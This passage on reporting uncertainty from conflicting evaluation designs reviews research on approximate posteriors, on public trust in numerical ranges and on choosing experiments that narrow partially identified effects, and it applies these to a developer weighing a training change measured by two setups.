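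Adding a standard error to the single figure doesn't always describe the uncertainty well. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) put an upper limit on how much readers can lose by treating an estimate and its standard error as a complete description of the uncertainty. They suggest comparing the bell curve implied by those two numbers with a distribution obtained by resampling the data, and publishing the whole distribution if the two differ much. When they tried this on articles from the 2021 *American Economic Review*, the bell curve worked well for some results and badly for others, sometimes within one article.

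Conflicting designs can produce the same difficulty. If A and B are equally likely to be valid, the probable effects cluster near −8 and −6, but a bell curve with the same mean and spread is centred on −7. The chance of a cut of more than 7.5 points is 33% under the bell curve and 48% under the two-peaked distribution. A reader who would adopt the training if that chance were at least 40% would wrongly reject it by relying on the bell curve.

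### How people respond to ranges

Communicators often fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with 4,249 people across four online experiments. Some participants read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a numerical range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

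| Form of uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range with a central figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The changes are in standard deviations, pooled over the four experiments. Giving a range reduced trust in the number very little and had almost no effect on trust in its source, while vague words reduced trust more. People's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source.

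In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in the source. Older results were more mixed. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants across several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

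When van der Bles and colleagues gave a range for the fall in unemployment without a central figure, trust in the number dropped by about a third of a standard deviation. When they included the central figure, the drop was small and not significant. For A and B, however, the obvious central figure is −7, which neither design supports. Giving both estimates, "8 points in one setup and 6 in the other", would be more accurate, but the experiments did not test that format. They also measured trust rather than the quality of decisions, and their ranges came from one source rather than two conflicting evaluations.

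### What researchers and developers publish

Vilfort finds that when economists estimate an effect with several research designs, some emphasize a precision-weighted average, some the estimate from the design they favour, and others the range. AI developers and testers sometimes report differing results separately. OpenAI did this for its mental health update, Anthropic for Mythos 5.1, and the UK AI Security Institute for the branches of its audits.

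Reporting results separately suits readers with different needs, provided they can compare the results. OpenAI's three figures had different baselines, so readers could not tell from them how much the choice of test mattered. For A and B, a useful report would give each setup's estimate and standard error for each type of task, and state how many runs the two teams shared. If the developer has already made a decision, the report can add the threshold, costs and weights behind it. A regulator who considers missed harm more serious than the developer does could then redo the calculation.

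### Choosing the next evaluation

A developer who can run one more evaluation should ask how much it would narrow the range. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, measure this by an experiment's "epistemic potency", which is the least it could narrow the range, whatever its result. Potency equals the current width of the range minus the greatest width that could remain after the experiment.

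One application of the method uses survey data on physical activity and diabetes. Under the assumed causal diagram, the data show only that activity changes the probability of avoiding diabetes by somewhere between −0.445 and +0.419, a range 0.864 wide. Trials that assign people to be active or inactive are one option to narrow this range. Another is to establish how often activity causes diabetes, which in practice may mean defending an assumption that it never does.

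| Option | Cost | Guaranteed narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| How often activity causes diabetes | 1 | 0.44 |
| Trial of inactivity | 2 | 0.36 |
| Trial of activity | 2 | 0.50 |
| First option and trial of activity | 3 | 0.50 |
| First option and trial of inactivity | 3 | 0.78 |

The trial of activity guarantees the most on its own, but adding the first option to it guarantees nothing more. The best pair is the first option and the trial of inactivity. An analyst therefore has to compare combinations, whose number grows very quickly. Maringgele and Etesami's rules for discarding useless experiments removed 50–88% of single candidates on average in their tests. Their method requires a known causal diagram, variables with a limited number of values, and exact knowledge of the existing data's distribution. Evaluation setups seldom meet these conditions, but a developer can still apply the criterion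 by hand.

Suppose the developer knows that A overstates the benefit and B understates it, so that even with unlimited data the cut could be anywhere between 6 and 8 points. More runs of either setup would not be guaranteed to narrow that range. A trial release accurate to within 1 point would not be guaranteed to narrow it either, because an estimate of 7 would leave the whole range possible. A trial accurate to within 0.6 points would leave a range at most 1.2 points wide.

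The narrowest range isn't always the most useful. After the more accurate trial, the cut could still be anywhere from 6.4 to 7.6 points. A developer who must adopt the training for everyone or no one, and whose threshold is 7 points, would then face a regret of up to 0.6. An evaluation that showed only whether the cut exceeded 7 points would leave a range of similar width, 1 point, but no regret. If the threshold were 4 points, the developer would have no reason to pay for either evaluation, because every value in the present range already favours adoption.
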